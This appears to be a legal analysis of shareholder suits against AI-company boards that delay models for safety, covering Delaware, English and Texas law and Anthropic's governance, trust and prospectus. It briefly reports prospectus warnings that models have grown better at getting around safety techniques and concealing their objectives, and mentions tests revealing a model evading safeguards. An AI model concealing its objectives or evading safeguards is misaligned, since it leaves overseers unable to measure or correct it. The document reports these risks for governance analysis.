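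Plaintiffs in an AI case would have particular trouble proving that directors knew of the danger. Petrin points out that it is hard to blame anyone for harms that nobody could easily anticipate, and that managers may miss warning signs because AI systems are opaque. But he argues that once courts are hearing cases about a type of harm, directors can hardly say that they had no warning of it. In 2026 a jury held Meta and YouTube liable for designing addictive platforms that had injured a young user, and the Harvard law professor John Coates asked what the boards of Meta and Alphabet would do with that fact. A federal judge in Florida had already allowed a suit over a child's suicide to proceed against Google and Character Technologies, a chatbot company. The case was settled, but other families have brought similar claims against AI companies.

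His argument works better for familiar harms than for catastrophes. A board can read the court papers on chatbots and suicide, but nobody has yet sued over an AI-assisted pandemic. Red flags for dangers like that would have to come from inside the company, for example from a test showing that a model could give useful help with a biological weapon, or a report that it had evaded its safeguards. SB 53 requires large developers to document how they identify such capabilities and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A director therefore could not easily claim later that the company had no way of knowing about the danger.

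More paperwork may not mean better supervision, though. Massey's board, for example, received quarterly safety reports. Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0*, warn that the EU's AI Act could lead boards to collect documents for show instead of exercising judgment. Their paper is mainly about companies that use AI, and the Act does not regulate boards directly, but the warning may also apply to developers, which produce even more of these documents.

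In a 2026 case about directors' duties, which Petrin discusses, an Australian federal court considered directors' use of AI to read board papers for them. The judge saw nothing wrong with using AI to help navigate a thick set of papers, but warned against treating its summaries as a substitute for reading them. The decision doesn't bind Delaware judges, but a director who approved a dangerous model after reading only a chatbot's summary of the test results would have a weak claim to the protection that courts give to informed decisions.

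To avoid the failures at Blue Bell and Boeing, an AI company's board would need to put someone in charge of safety at board level, discuss it regularly, and require staff to report dangerous test results and serious incidents without being asked. It would also have to act on what it learned and record that it had. If something went wrong, shareholders' lawyers would ask for the board's minutes first. None of this costs much compared with training a model, so shareholders would have no realistic complaint about the expense.

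## An ordinary company delays a model: the shareholder suit step by step

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an ordinary Delaware corporation listed on a stock exchange postpones a model for three months of safety testing. The delay costs $400 million and cuts the chance of a disaster from 3% to 1%. One of the company's nine directors is its chief executive, and the other eight don't work there and have no stake in a rival. The certificate of incorporation contains an exculpation clause. A shareholder who thinks the directors have thrown money away sues them in the Court of Chancery.

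The outcome depends heavily on what the directors wrote down. In the first version, the directors cite long-term value in the minutes. They estimate that a disaster would cost the company $25 billion in damages and lost customers, so they expect the delay to make shareholders $100 million better off on average. In the second, the minutes show that the directors read the test results, questioned the safety staff and voted, but give no reason for the delay. In the third, the directors estimate that a disaster would cost the company $10 billion, and they announce that they are making shareholders $200 million worse off on average for the sake of humanity.

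### Standing and demand

The shareholder has to bring a derivative suit. Since Tooley v. Donaldson, Lufkin & Jenrette (2004), Delaware courts have decided whether a suit is derivative by asking who suffered the harm and who would receive the money. The company lost three months of business, and its shareholders lost money only because their shares fell in value, so the claim belongs to the company. The shareholder must have owned at least one share when the board ordered the delay and must keep it until the case ends.

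Because the claim belongs to the company, the board normally decides whether to pursue it. A shareholder who asks the board to sue concedes that the directors are fit to consider the request, and the business judgment rule then protects their refusal. Most shareholders therefore skip the request and argue that it would have been futile. In United Food v. Zuckerberg (2021), the Delaware Supreme Court told judges to ask whether each director gained a material personal benefit from the decision, faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lacks independence from someone who meets either of those conditions. A request is futile if any of the three applies to each of at least half the directors, which here means five of the nine.

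None of these directors gained anything from the delay, and those who own shares lost money along with the other shareholders. The shareholder must therefore allege specific facts showing that five of them would probably be held liable, without being able to question witnesses. If the minutes record long-term value as the reason for the delay, or record no reason, the suit will almost certainly end at this stage.

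If the directors announced a sacrifice, the shareholder's suit has a real chance of proceeding, because all nine approved the announcement. The company could still regain control of the claim. Judges look at the board in office when the shareholder sues, so if five new directors have joined since the delay, the shareholder must first ask the board to bring the claim. The board can also appoint a committee of directors who had no part in the decision, and the committee can ask the court to end the case if it concludes that suing would do the company more harm than good.

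### Exculpation

The shareholder might argue that the directors were careless, for instance because they accepted the safety team's request for a three-month delay without asking whether one month would be enough. The exculpation clause rules out damages for this, however poor the discussion was. The shareholder also can't use the carelessness to show that asking the board to sue would have been futile, because the directors face no likelihood of liability on a claim that the clause covers.

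Officers have less protection than directors. Since 2022, Delaware has let companies extend these clauses to senior officers, but the clauses don't protect officers in derivative suits. A chief executive who delayed the model without consulting the board could owe the company damages if the decision was grossly negligent. An executive who wants to delay a model is therefore safer if the board votes on the delay.

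### Bad faith

The exculpation clause does not protect directors who act in bad faith, for instance by intentionally pursuing a purpose other than the company's good.

When the minutes cite long-term value, the shareholder can argue that the directors' $25 billion estimate is far too high, but an honest mistake is not bad faith. The shareholder would need evidence that the directors did not believe their own estimate, such as an email in which one of them calls it a story for the lawyers. Shareholders will rarely find such an email before suing, because Delaware's 2025 amendments restrict inspections of company records. Directors who don't mean what they write also take another risk, because Weiss warns that managers who misrepresent to investors how they balance safety against returns may commit securities fraud.

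When the minutes give no reason, the judge asks whether any rational business purpose could explain the delay. The company's lawyers can easily suggest one, as the Illinois judges did for the Cubs' owner. Minutes that didn't mention food safety hurt Blue Bell's directors because they had a duty to monitor it, but directors have no similar duty to record their reason for every business decision.

A board should still keep minutes. Under the 2025 amendments, a judge can order a company without minutes to hand over equivalent records, which may include emails. If the company has minutes, a shareholder who wants more records must show a compelling need and meet a high standard of proof. If a slide shown to the board predicted a $200 million loss, the silent board would look much more like the one that announced a sacrifice.

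The other main part of the 2025 amendments protects certain deals in which a director, officer or controlling shareholder has a personal interest. It hardly affects this suit, because nobody here has such an interest. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in Rutledge v. Clearway Energy (2026).

The shareholder has a strong claim if the directors announced the delay as a sacrifice, because they said they were acting for somebody other than the company. The shareholder would cite the Trados and craigslist decisions.

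The directors' best answer may come from the law on charitable giving. Delaware's code lets corporations donate for the public welfare. In Theodora Holding v. Henderson (1969), the Court of Chancery upheld a gift worth about half a million dollars because its size was reasonable. The court used the limit on tax-deductible gifts, then 5% of a company's income, as a guide. The directors could argue that if a company with $10 billion of taxable income may give $200 million to hospitals, it may give up the same amount to prevent a disaster. The comparison is sensible, but a delay is not a donation, and judges who approve gifts have usually pointed to some benefit for the company.

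The claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, though this is much less certain than the outcome of the other two versions. In Trados the directors had conflicts of interest, in the craigslist case they were fighting another shareholder, and in the Meta case the plaintiff wanted the board to care more about outsiders. None of these rulings held directors liable for an ordinary operating decision they made openly and without personal gain.

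### Waste

A shareholder who cannot prove bad faith may allege waste instead. In April 2026, a shareholder included a waste claim in a derivative suit against current and former directors and officers of the software company Adobe, according to The D&O Diary's *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit* (2026).

The claim should fail in all three versions. Even on the $10 billion estimate, the company spends $400 million and reduces its own expected losses by $200 million. It also learns more about its model and may fix faults that would have annoyed customers. That may be a bad bargain, but it is not irrational enough to be waste. A shareholder would have a better case if the board held the model back for another year after the tests had finished and found nothing wrong, with no plan for using the time.

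### What a judge could order

The shareholder would most like an order to release the model. A full trial would take far longer than three months, so the judge would have to act before hearing most of the evidence. Courts seldom do this when money can make up for the loss, as it can for lost sales. A judge would also hesitate to force the release of a product that might do $100 billion of damage. The board could also meet again the next day and order the same delay for a commercial reason. The shareholder would call this a pretext and point to the earlier announcement, but the judge would then be reviewing a new decision.

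Damages would go to the company. The shareholder would ask for the $400 million of lost business, and the directors would want to subtract the $200 million of risk they avoided. Even the remaining $200 million would come to about $22 million for each director. Delaware does not let a company reimburse its directors for damages they owe it in a derivative suit, but insurers may pay. Policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a final judgment establishes it, so both sides have a reason to settle before then.

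Little of the money would reach the shareholder who sued. An investor with 0.01% of the shares would be about $20,000 better off if the company recovered $200 million. The lawyers have more to gain, since they usually take their fee from whatever they win for the company. So they look for cases likely to survive a motion to dismiss, and a public announcement that the directors are sacrificing shareholders' interests would attract them.

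| | Minutes cite long-term value | Minutes give no reason | Board announces a sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Any continuous shareholder | Any continuous shareholder | Any continuous shareholder |
| Demand on the board | Required | Required | Probably futile while the same directors are in office |
| Carelessness | No damages | No damages | No damages |
| Bad faith | Claim fails | Claim fails unless other papers reveal a sacrifice | Strong but untested claim |
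| Waste | Claim fails | Claim fails | Claim probably fails |
| Likely end | Early dismissal | Early dismissal | Settlement, largely paid by insurers |
| Confidence | Very high | High | Low |

### Weiss's four protections

Weiss reaches a similar conclusion about startups. He argues that directors who take safety seriously often breach no duty, and that when they do breach one, the people who might sue usually lack the evidence, capacity or motivation to win.

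Two of the protections he lists, the business case for safety and the business judgment rule, cover a board that cites long-term value or gives no reason, but neither helps directors who have said they expect shareholders to lose money.

Weiss cites scholars who think the business judgment rule makes the duty to maximise shareholders' wealth practically unenforceable unless directors openly admit that they put others first. The hypothetical suit supports this view.

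The other two protections are covenants not to sue, in which investors promise not to bring certain claims, and investors' reluctance to take founders to court. Weiss reports that venture capitalists avoid criticising founders in public, and anecdotal evidence suggests that they hesitate to do so even in board meetings. When startup investors do sue, they are usually fighting over a new round of financing or a sale of the company, where their potential losses are easier to measure than the cost of a product delay.

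This reluctance offers little protection once a company's shares trade on an exchange, because lawyers can then easily find a shareholder willing to sue. A public company's directors therefore depend mainly on the business case for safety and the business judgment rule.

### How far investors can promise not to sue

The main decision on covenants not to sue involved Fugue, a startup that sold security software for cloud computing. Venture capital funds had invested almost $39 million in it. In 2021 it needed cash but could not find a buyer, and the funds did not want to invest more. The investor George Rich led a group that put in about $8 million. In return, he required the funds to support any later sale that met eight conditions and to promise not to sue over it, even for breach of fiduciary duty.

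A possible buyer appeared within months. Rich and his fellow directors then issued more cheap shares, some of them to themselves, and the company was soon sold for $120 million. The funds sued despite their promise. In *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, Laster (2023) held that the promise was valid because it covered a specific kind of transaction and experienced investors had accepted it in exchange for something they wanted. But he let the suit continue because Delaware law does not allow such a promise to block claims of intentional harm. The facts suggested that the directors might have deliberately enriched themselves at other shareholders' expense.

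An AI startup could try a similar clause, in which its investors promise not to sue over any delay of up to six months that the board orders after a model fails a named safety test. A promise never to sue over anything related to safety would be riskier, since Laster wrote that a broad waiver of fiduciary claims "would be a non-starter". He also thought even a narrow promise would probably be unreasonable if it bound retail shareholders, so the clause would be of little use after the company listed its shares.

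The promise also binds only the people who sign it. A suit over a delay belongs to the company, so any shareholder who has not signed could still bring it.

The covenant probably wouldn't help directors who announce a sacrifice either, although theirs is the only version of the suit in which directors need it. They could argue that they had tried to help the public, while Fugue's directors were accused of helping themselves, but on Weiss's reading the limit on intentional breaches applies in both cases.

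### Real lawsuits over AI and safety

No shareholder appears to have sued an AI company's board for being too careful. This is weak evidence that boards are safe from such suits, because nobody keeps a complete list of the suits and shareholders' letters to boards usually stay private. Boards may also have rarely delayed a model at serious cost, which would have given shareholders little to complain about.

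In November 2026, a shareholder sued Alphabet's board over the opposite problem. The derivative suit, filed in a California federal court, accuses the board of ignoring warnings that the company was training AI unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints, according to Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*. It names chief executive Sundar Pichai and 12 others, and connects those risks to $169.6 billion that Alphabet spent buying back its own shares, according to *Alphabet investor sues Pichai and 12 others over Google's AI training data* (Rijo, 2026).

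People outside the companies have also sued over inadequate safety. Four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Because they are not shareholders, they rely on California's unfair competition law instead of directors' duties.

The closest case to a suit over too much safety came from customers. On 18 September 2026, four paying users sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made their subscriptions less valuable. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust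 laws* (2026) reports that the users do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

Antitrust law is a separate risk from directors' duties, and it applies mainly when companies act together. A board that delays its own model without consulting rivals has made no agreement with them. If several companies agree to delay, each may lose less business to the others, but their customers may have an antitrust claim. Even if the delay made everyone safer, directors who knew the agreement was illegal would also breach their duty of loyalty, as Massey's directors allegedly did.

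### The slowdown statements of September 2026

The customers were reacting to statements the companies' leaders had made six days earlier. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities. According to *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026), he wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments to seek a global arrangement.

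Elon Musk, who heads SpaceX and its AI business, wrote an hour later that "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). That evening Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent, Alphabet, wrote that the details needed work but "the direction is correct". Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, neither Alphabet nor SpaceX is known to be a public benefit corporation, so Musk's and Hassabis's remarks are a better test of what ordinary companies can do.

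A shareholder would struggle to build a lawsuit on Musk's and Hassabis's public endorsements of a policy. Neither man announced that his board had delayed a model or said that shareholders should lose money. Without a company decision and a resulting loss, a court has nothing to award damages for.

If either board later ordered a delay, it could give a commercial reason. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose. He noted that Senator Bernie Sanders was already pressing to make the most advanced AI illegal. A board that accepts a three-month delay to make a ban less likely is protecting the company's value, and it could honestly say so in its minutes.

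AI optimism had been the main driver of stock market gains over the previous year, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), an AFP report on how investors weighed the possible cost of a slowdown. Investors therefore had reason to care, yet by early December no shareholder demand or lawsuit over the statements had become public. Shareholders may have doubted that the companies would slow down. Some may also have welcomed a slowdown that applied to every developer, since it would cost each company less than delaying alone.

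### The same suit in England

English law gives directors a similar aim but makes it harder for a shareholder to sue them. Under *Companies Act 2006, Section 172* (2006), a director must act in the way "he considers, in good faith", most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members, meaning its shareholders. The director must also have regard to matters including the long term, employees, the community and the environment. The government's explanatory notes, *Companies Act 2006, Commentary on Individual Duties* (2006), call this "enlightened shareholder value".

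A shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue a derivative claim. The environmental charity ClientEarth, which owned 27 shares in the oil company Shell, asked for that permission in 2023. It accused Shell's directors of managing climate risk so badly that they had breached their duties, and wanted the court to make them adopt a proper strategy. In *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, Trower (2023) refused permission.

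Trower's reasons would help a board that delayed a model. The test under section 172 is what the directors honestly believed, so they do not breach it even if their belief was unreasonable and mistaken. Directors also have a duty of reasonable care, but to prove a breach of that duty ClientEarth had to show that no reasonable board could have reached the same conclusion, and it offered no admissible expert evidence of this. Directors must weigh climate risk against many other concerns, and Trower thought judges were poorly equipped to redo that weighing. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who thinks an AI company's board gave too much weight to safety would need expert evidence that no reasonable board could have agreed to the delay.

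A judge would almost certainly refuse permission if the board minuted long-term value as its reason for the delay, and very probably if it minuted no reason. A board that announced it was sacrificing shareholders' interests would be harder to defend, because it could hardly claim to have thought the delay best for them. Even if the directors breached their duty, the judge must refuse permission if a director loyal to the company would not pursue the claim, or if the company has validly authorised or ratified the board's decision. The judge must also pay particular attention to the views of shareholders with no personal interest in the matter. Shell's shareholders had backed its climate strategy with 88.4% of votes in 2021 and 80% in 2022, which counted strongly against ClientEarth. An AI company's board could also put its delay to a shareholder vote.

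Trower also inferred from ClientEarth's tiny holding that it was really pursuing its own policy agenda. A large investor who wanted more profit would not face that inference, but an activist who bought a few shares to speed up AI might. The order ClientEarth wanted was too vague for a court to enforce. An order to release the model on Monday would be precise enough, but it would still replace the board's commercial judgment with the court's.

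English law also lets a company choose a different goal. If its purposes include something other than its members' benefit, *Companies Act 2006, Section 172* requires directors to pursue those purposes to that extent. An AI company could therefore make public safety one of its purposes, and its directors would not need to justify every precaution by its benefit to shareholders. Even without such a clause, *England & Wales & Windfalls* found that directors of an English AI developer would not breach their duties if the company signed a "windfall clause", a promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. However, the project was shelved in 2023, and promising to give away hypothetical profits is easier to defend than accepting a loss this year.

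Google DeepMind is based in London, but Alphabet owns all of it. Investors who objected to a delay there would normally sue Alphabet's directors under Delaware law.

### The same suit in Texas

Texas offers directors the most protection of the three. Musk moved the legal homes of SpaceX and Tesla there in 2024 after a dispute in Delaware over his Tesla pay, according to *Corporate Law Overhaul*, a note by the law firm Dykema. The following year, Texas changed its law to attract more companies. Supporters said the changes would shield directors from frivolous suits and help make Texas "the corporate law capital of America", according to the Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis*.

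The statute, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025), covers companies listed on a national stock exchange and others that opt in through their governing documents. Under it, courts presume that directors act in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and within the law. A shareholder must rebut at least one of these presumptions and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law, or an act beyond the company's powers.

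The suit would fail if the directors cited long-term value in the minutes or gave no reason. If they announced a sacrifice, the shareholder could use their own words to rebut the presumption that they were serving the company's interests. The shareholder would then have to show that the delay was intentional misconduct. The delay was intentional, but the directors could argue that an open and lawful attempt to prevent a disaster isn't misconduct. Texas judges have little case law on this, so the answer is uncertain.

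Many shareholders would never reach that question. The statute lets listed companies, and companies with at least 500 shareholders that have opted in, set a minimum shareholding of up to 3% for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% minimum would be $30 billion of stock. Shareholders can combine their holdings to meet the minimum, but they would need to recruit large funds. Delaware has no such minimum. Texas also excludes most emails and text messages from the records that shareholders can inspect, which makes it harder to discover that a board's stated reason was false.

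The ownership threshold protects careless directors as well as careful ones. If a Texas AI company's board ignored evidence that its model was dangerous, a shareholder with 1% of the stock might be unable to bring an oversight suit like those against Blue Bell's and Boeing's directors.

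## Anthropic: a public benefit corporation with a safety trust goes public

A shareholder who sued Anthropic's directors for delaying a model would probably lose, even if the directors had said the delay would hurt shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), so its directors may protect the public at shareholders' expense. A trust with no financial stake also chooses most of the directors. Critics doubt that these arrangements will hold after Anthropic's listing on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

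### Three interests to balance

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation code requires a PBC's directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. Anthropic's certificate names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The 2021 version, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, referred instead to "the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Both versions make developing AI part of the public benefit, so a board can argue that releasing a model serves that benefit as well as the shareholders.

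The code sets no weights for the three interests. Directors satisfy their duties if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and avoid any decision that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". This test is about as lenient as the business judgment rule, but it lets directors pursue a different goal. Suppose Anthropic's board considered the three-month delay that leaves shareholders $200 million worse off on average and saves outsiders $2 billion. It could order the delay, record both figures in the minutes and state there that it was putting the public first. Those minutes would help to show that the directors had done the balancing the code requires, whereas in an ordinary corporation they would be a shareholder's best evidence of bad faith.

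The same test would protect Anthropic's directors if they released the model immediately. They could reason that customers would benefit, that the revenue would pay for safety research, or that a less careful rival was about to release something similar. A judge who disagreed would still have to accept the decision if a sensible person could have made it. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that the PBC form allows directors to balance the public's interests against those of shareholders but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone other than shareholders.

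Owning shares also does not, by itself, give a director a conflict of interest in striking the balance. According to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), each of the seven co-founders has a stake worth more than $20 billion. Two of them, chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei, sit on the board and can vote on a delay that would reduce their fortunes.

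### Who can sue over the balance

Only shareholders can sue a board for failing to balance the three interests. Section 367 requires those suing to own at least 2% of the company's shares between them. If the shares trade on a national exchange, $2 million worth is enough when that is less than 2%. At a company worth $1 trillion, this lowers the threshold from $20 billion to $2 million, or 0.0002% of the shares. Going public therefore let many more people bring this suit.

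Some of them work at Anthropic. NPR puts the combined equity of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at about $232 billion, an average of $44 million each, so many could meet the threshold alone if they hold shares and not just options. An employee who thought the board was neglecting safety could sue it, although few people would want to sue their employer. The trust probably could not, because its single share has no economic rights and so hardly any market value. People injured by an AI system cannot use the section. The $2 million threshold is the same whether an investor thinks Anthropic is too cautious or reckless.

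The winner of such a suit would get little. Unless the certificate provides otherwise, a director with no conflict of interest who fails to balance the required interests has not acted disloyally or in bad faith for the purposes of exculpation, so an exculpation clause rules out damages. A judge could still declare a breach or block a decision, but the code doesn't describe any special remedy. Judges who avoid second-guessing business decisions are also unlikely to be more willing to decide how much profit a company should give up for humanity.

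No Delaware court appears to have held that a PBC's directors failed to balance shareholders' interests with those of others, or ordered them to give the public more weight. The Drakes Landing ruling, described earlier, confirmed the freedom the form gives directors. The PBC form lets directors pursue safety at shareholders' expense but does very little to make them do so.

Publicity may do slightly more. Delaware requires a PBC to report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. Anthropic has promised a public report every year, starting with its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which ends with a commentary by the trust. The report's goals include solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety "a universal practice backstopped by law". Daniela Amodei writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take the company's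 progress on faith. But Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment itself.

A company can also stop being a PBC. Since 2020, this has required only an ordinary amendment to the certificate of incorporation, unless the certificate sets a stricter requirement. The board has to propose the amendment, so whoever appoints the directors has considerable influence over whether the company remains a PBC.

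### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust because it thought the PBC form was not enough on its own. The trust has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors after consulting Anthropic's directors and chief executive. A special share lets them appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

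The prospectus expressly denies the trustees authority over day-to-day management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). The company must give them advance notice of certain major actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model. But if they object to a release, their main power is to replace the directors who approved it, and the model might already be in use by the time they do. The threat of removal may still influence a director who knows that the trustees are worried.

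Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had not found an explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say over releasing a dangerous model. He called the trust "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust's majority on the board has also been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post, reports that one of the trust's four directors resigned in May 2026 and that the trustees had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he and the two other shareholder-elected directors could have outvoted the trust's appointees. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

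Of the five trustees Anthropic named in 2023, only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, still serves. He runs a global health charity. The other current trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat is empty. The 2023 group included Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Experience running institutions is useful to the trustees because their main job is choosing directors, but they would need outside advice to judge whether a director has taken a bad risk with a model.

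If the trustees neglect their task, the public cannot sue them either. The lawyers who designed the trust wrote for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough equity for long enough. Most of the people who can hold the trustees to their mission therefore have a financial stake in Anthropic.

### Founders with 50.1% of the votes

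The prospectus of October 2026 added a second group of controllers. It divides Anthropic's stock into five classes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but at most 49.9% in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of three directors | No |
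| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| T | The trust | Appoints and removes four directors | No |

Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* that four people can control the 50.1% of votes, because a majority of the seven founders decides how to cast them. If no majority agrees, the votes follow the split among Class A shares. The founders' control lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of them still at the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. His figures imply that the founders own only about a tenth of the business.

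The new structure almost eliminates shareholders' votes as a source of the pressure on directors that Anthropic described in 2023. An investment fund that wants Claude models released faster cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes, however many shares it buys. The PBC form had already weakened the threat of lawsuits. The pressure from pay in shares remains, because founders and employees hold so much stock.

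### How the trust can end

Under the 2023 arrangement, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required share grew as the trust gained power. Anthropic presented this override as a failsafe for an experiment but did not publish the thresholds. An early critique, *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Fried and Reiter, who prefer Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, see the same weakness. Before the listing, the certificate of incorporation did not contain the override, so loops inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

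The rule at the time of the listing was different. NPR reports that dissolving the trust would take the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, writes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. These accounts may describe the same rule, since Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that Anthropic planned to give employees a special class of stock with tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues. If the founders' 50.1% counted towards the shareholder majority, they could meet both conditions by agreeing among themselves, and a separate employee vote would be the only other check.

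The change protects the trust from outside investors, who can no longer end it unless every founder agrees. But if the founders and employees want to remove the trust, they no longer need to persuade a supermajority of investors. Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita told NPR that this might happen if the trustees wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, and the founders and employees joined forces to "neutralize their control rights".

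Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens but doesn't remove the financial motive for a risky release. A founder with $20 billion in equity would still keep $4 billion, and may also want the causes they support to receive more.

### What the prospectus tells investors

On the first page of its prospectus, Anthropic tells buyers that its directors must weigh other people's interests as well as shareholders'. It later warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well they are aligned. Risks of all kinds take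 up about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages.

The filing gives investors a less vivid idea of what safety might cost them. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. As he reads the filing, Anthropic will on its own initiative let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will slow the development of its most advanced models only if the rest of the industry does too.

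These statements matter if an investor later claims to have been misled. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can recover losses if the registration statement contained an important falsehood or left out a fact needed to make it accurate. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them, but a fall in the share price alone is not enough. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months and its shares dropped by 5%, a buyer would struggle to argue that the company had hidden that possibility, because the filing's first page describes a duty to balance profit against the public's interests. Judges also tend to dismiss claims about predictions that came with specific warnings.

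Warnings give much less protection to a company that turns out to be less careful than it claimed. If Anthropic described a safeguard that it had already stopped using, the description would be false even if the company also warned at length about extinction. A warning can itself mislead if the danger has already materialised. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed a suit against Alphabet to proceed on this ground, because the company had found a flaw that exposed users' private data and then told investors that its risks were unchanged.

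So disclosure mostly favours caution, though the vagueness Mowshowitz describes limits the benefit. An investor who lost money because Anthropic paused alone for two years could point to passages suggesting that it would slow down only if its rivals did too. The company would reply that it never promised to keep pace with them.

Telling investors about a safety mission also doesn't replace the PBC form. eBay knew how craigslist was run when it bought its stake, yet the Court of Chancery still held the directors to the ordinary duty to shareholders. Disclosure protects a company against claims of deceit, but directors can pursue the mission at investors' expense only if their duties are changed.

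### The promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause the training or release of more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version that no longer commits the company to pausing on its own. The new policy separates the precautions Anthropic will take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

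Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It added that tests often could not clearly show whether a model had become dangerous, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone.

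When Anthropic gave up its most expensive safety commitment, the reasons it gave were about competitors, and it did not cite a duty to shareholders. Its directors had no duty to maximise profit, and Delaware law left them free to keep the commitment even if it made shareholders poorer. This counts against the argument that company law is what stops AI developers from being careful.

Those reasons also partly concern the public's interests. In the three-month example, if a careless rival released a similar model and cancelled nine tenths of the benefit, outsiders would gain only $200 million on average, which is no more than shareholders would lose. A board that balanced the two honestly might then decide against the delay. But competition is what makes pausing expensive, and a promise to pause is worth most when a company would otherwise be tempted to carry on. Every developer could also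 reason this way, and then none of them would pause.

The episode is an incomplete test of the trust because its appointees did not become a majority of the board until April 2026, seven weeks after the change. But the earlier policy required the board to consult the trust about amendments, no trustee is known to have objected publicly, and the board has not restored the promise since the trust's appointees gained a majority.

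Anthropic's defenders can point out that, in the same month, the company lost business by refusing to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose. It refused because those purposes could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. The company warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to delay or avoid purchases.

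The refusal shows that Anthropic will sometimes accept a commercial loss on principle. It is weaker evidence of the PBC form's effect, because the directors of an ordinary company could have defended the same decision as a way to keep employees and reassure other customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, credits the company with bold stands at substantial cost and a relatively strong safety culture, though he considers that culture inadequate. Others have been less forgiving, and Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

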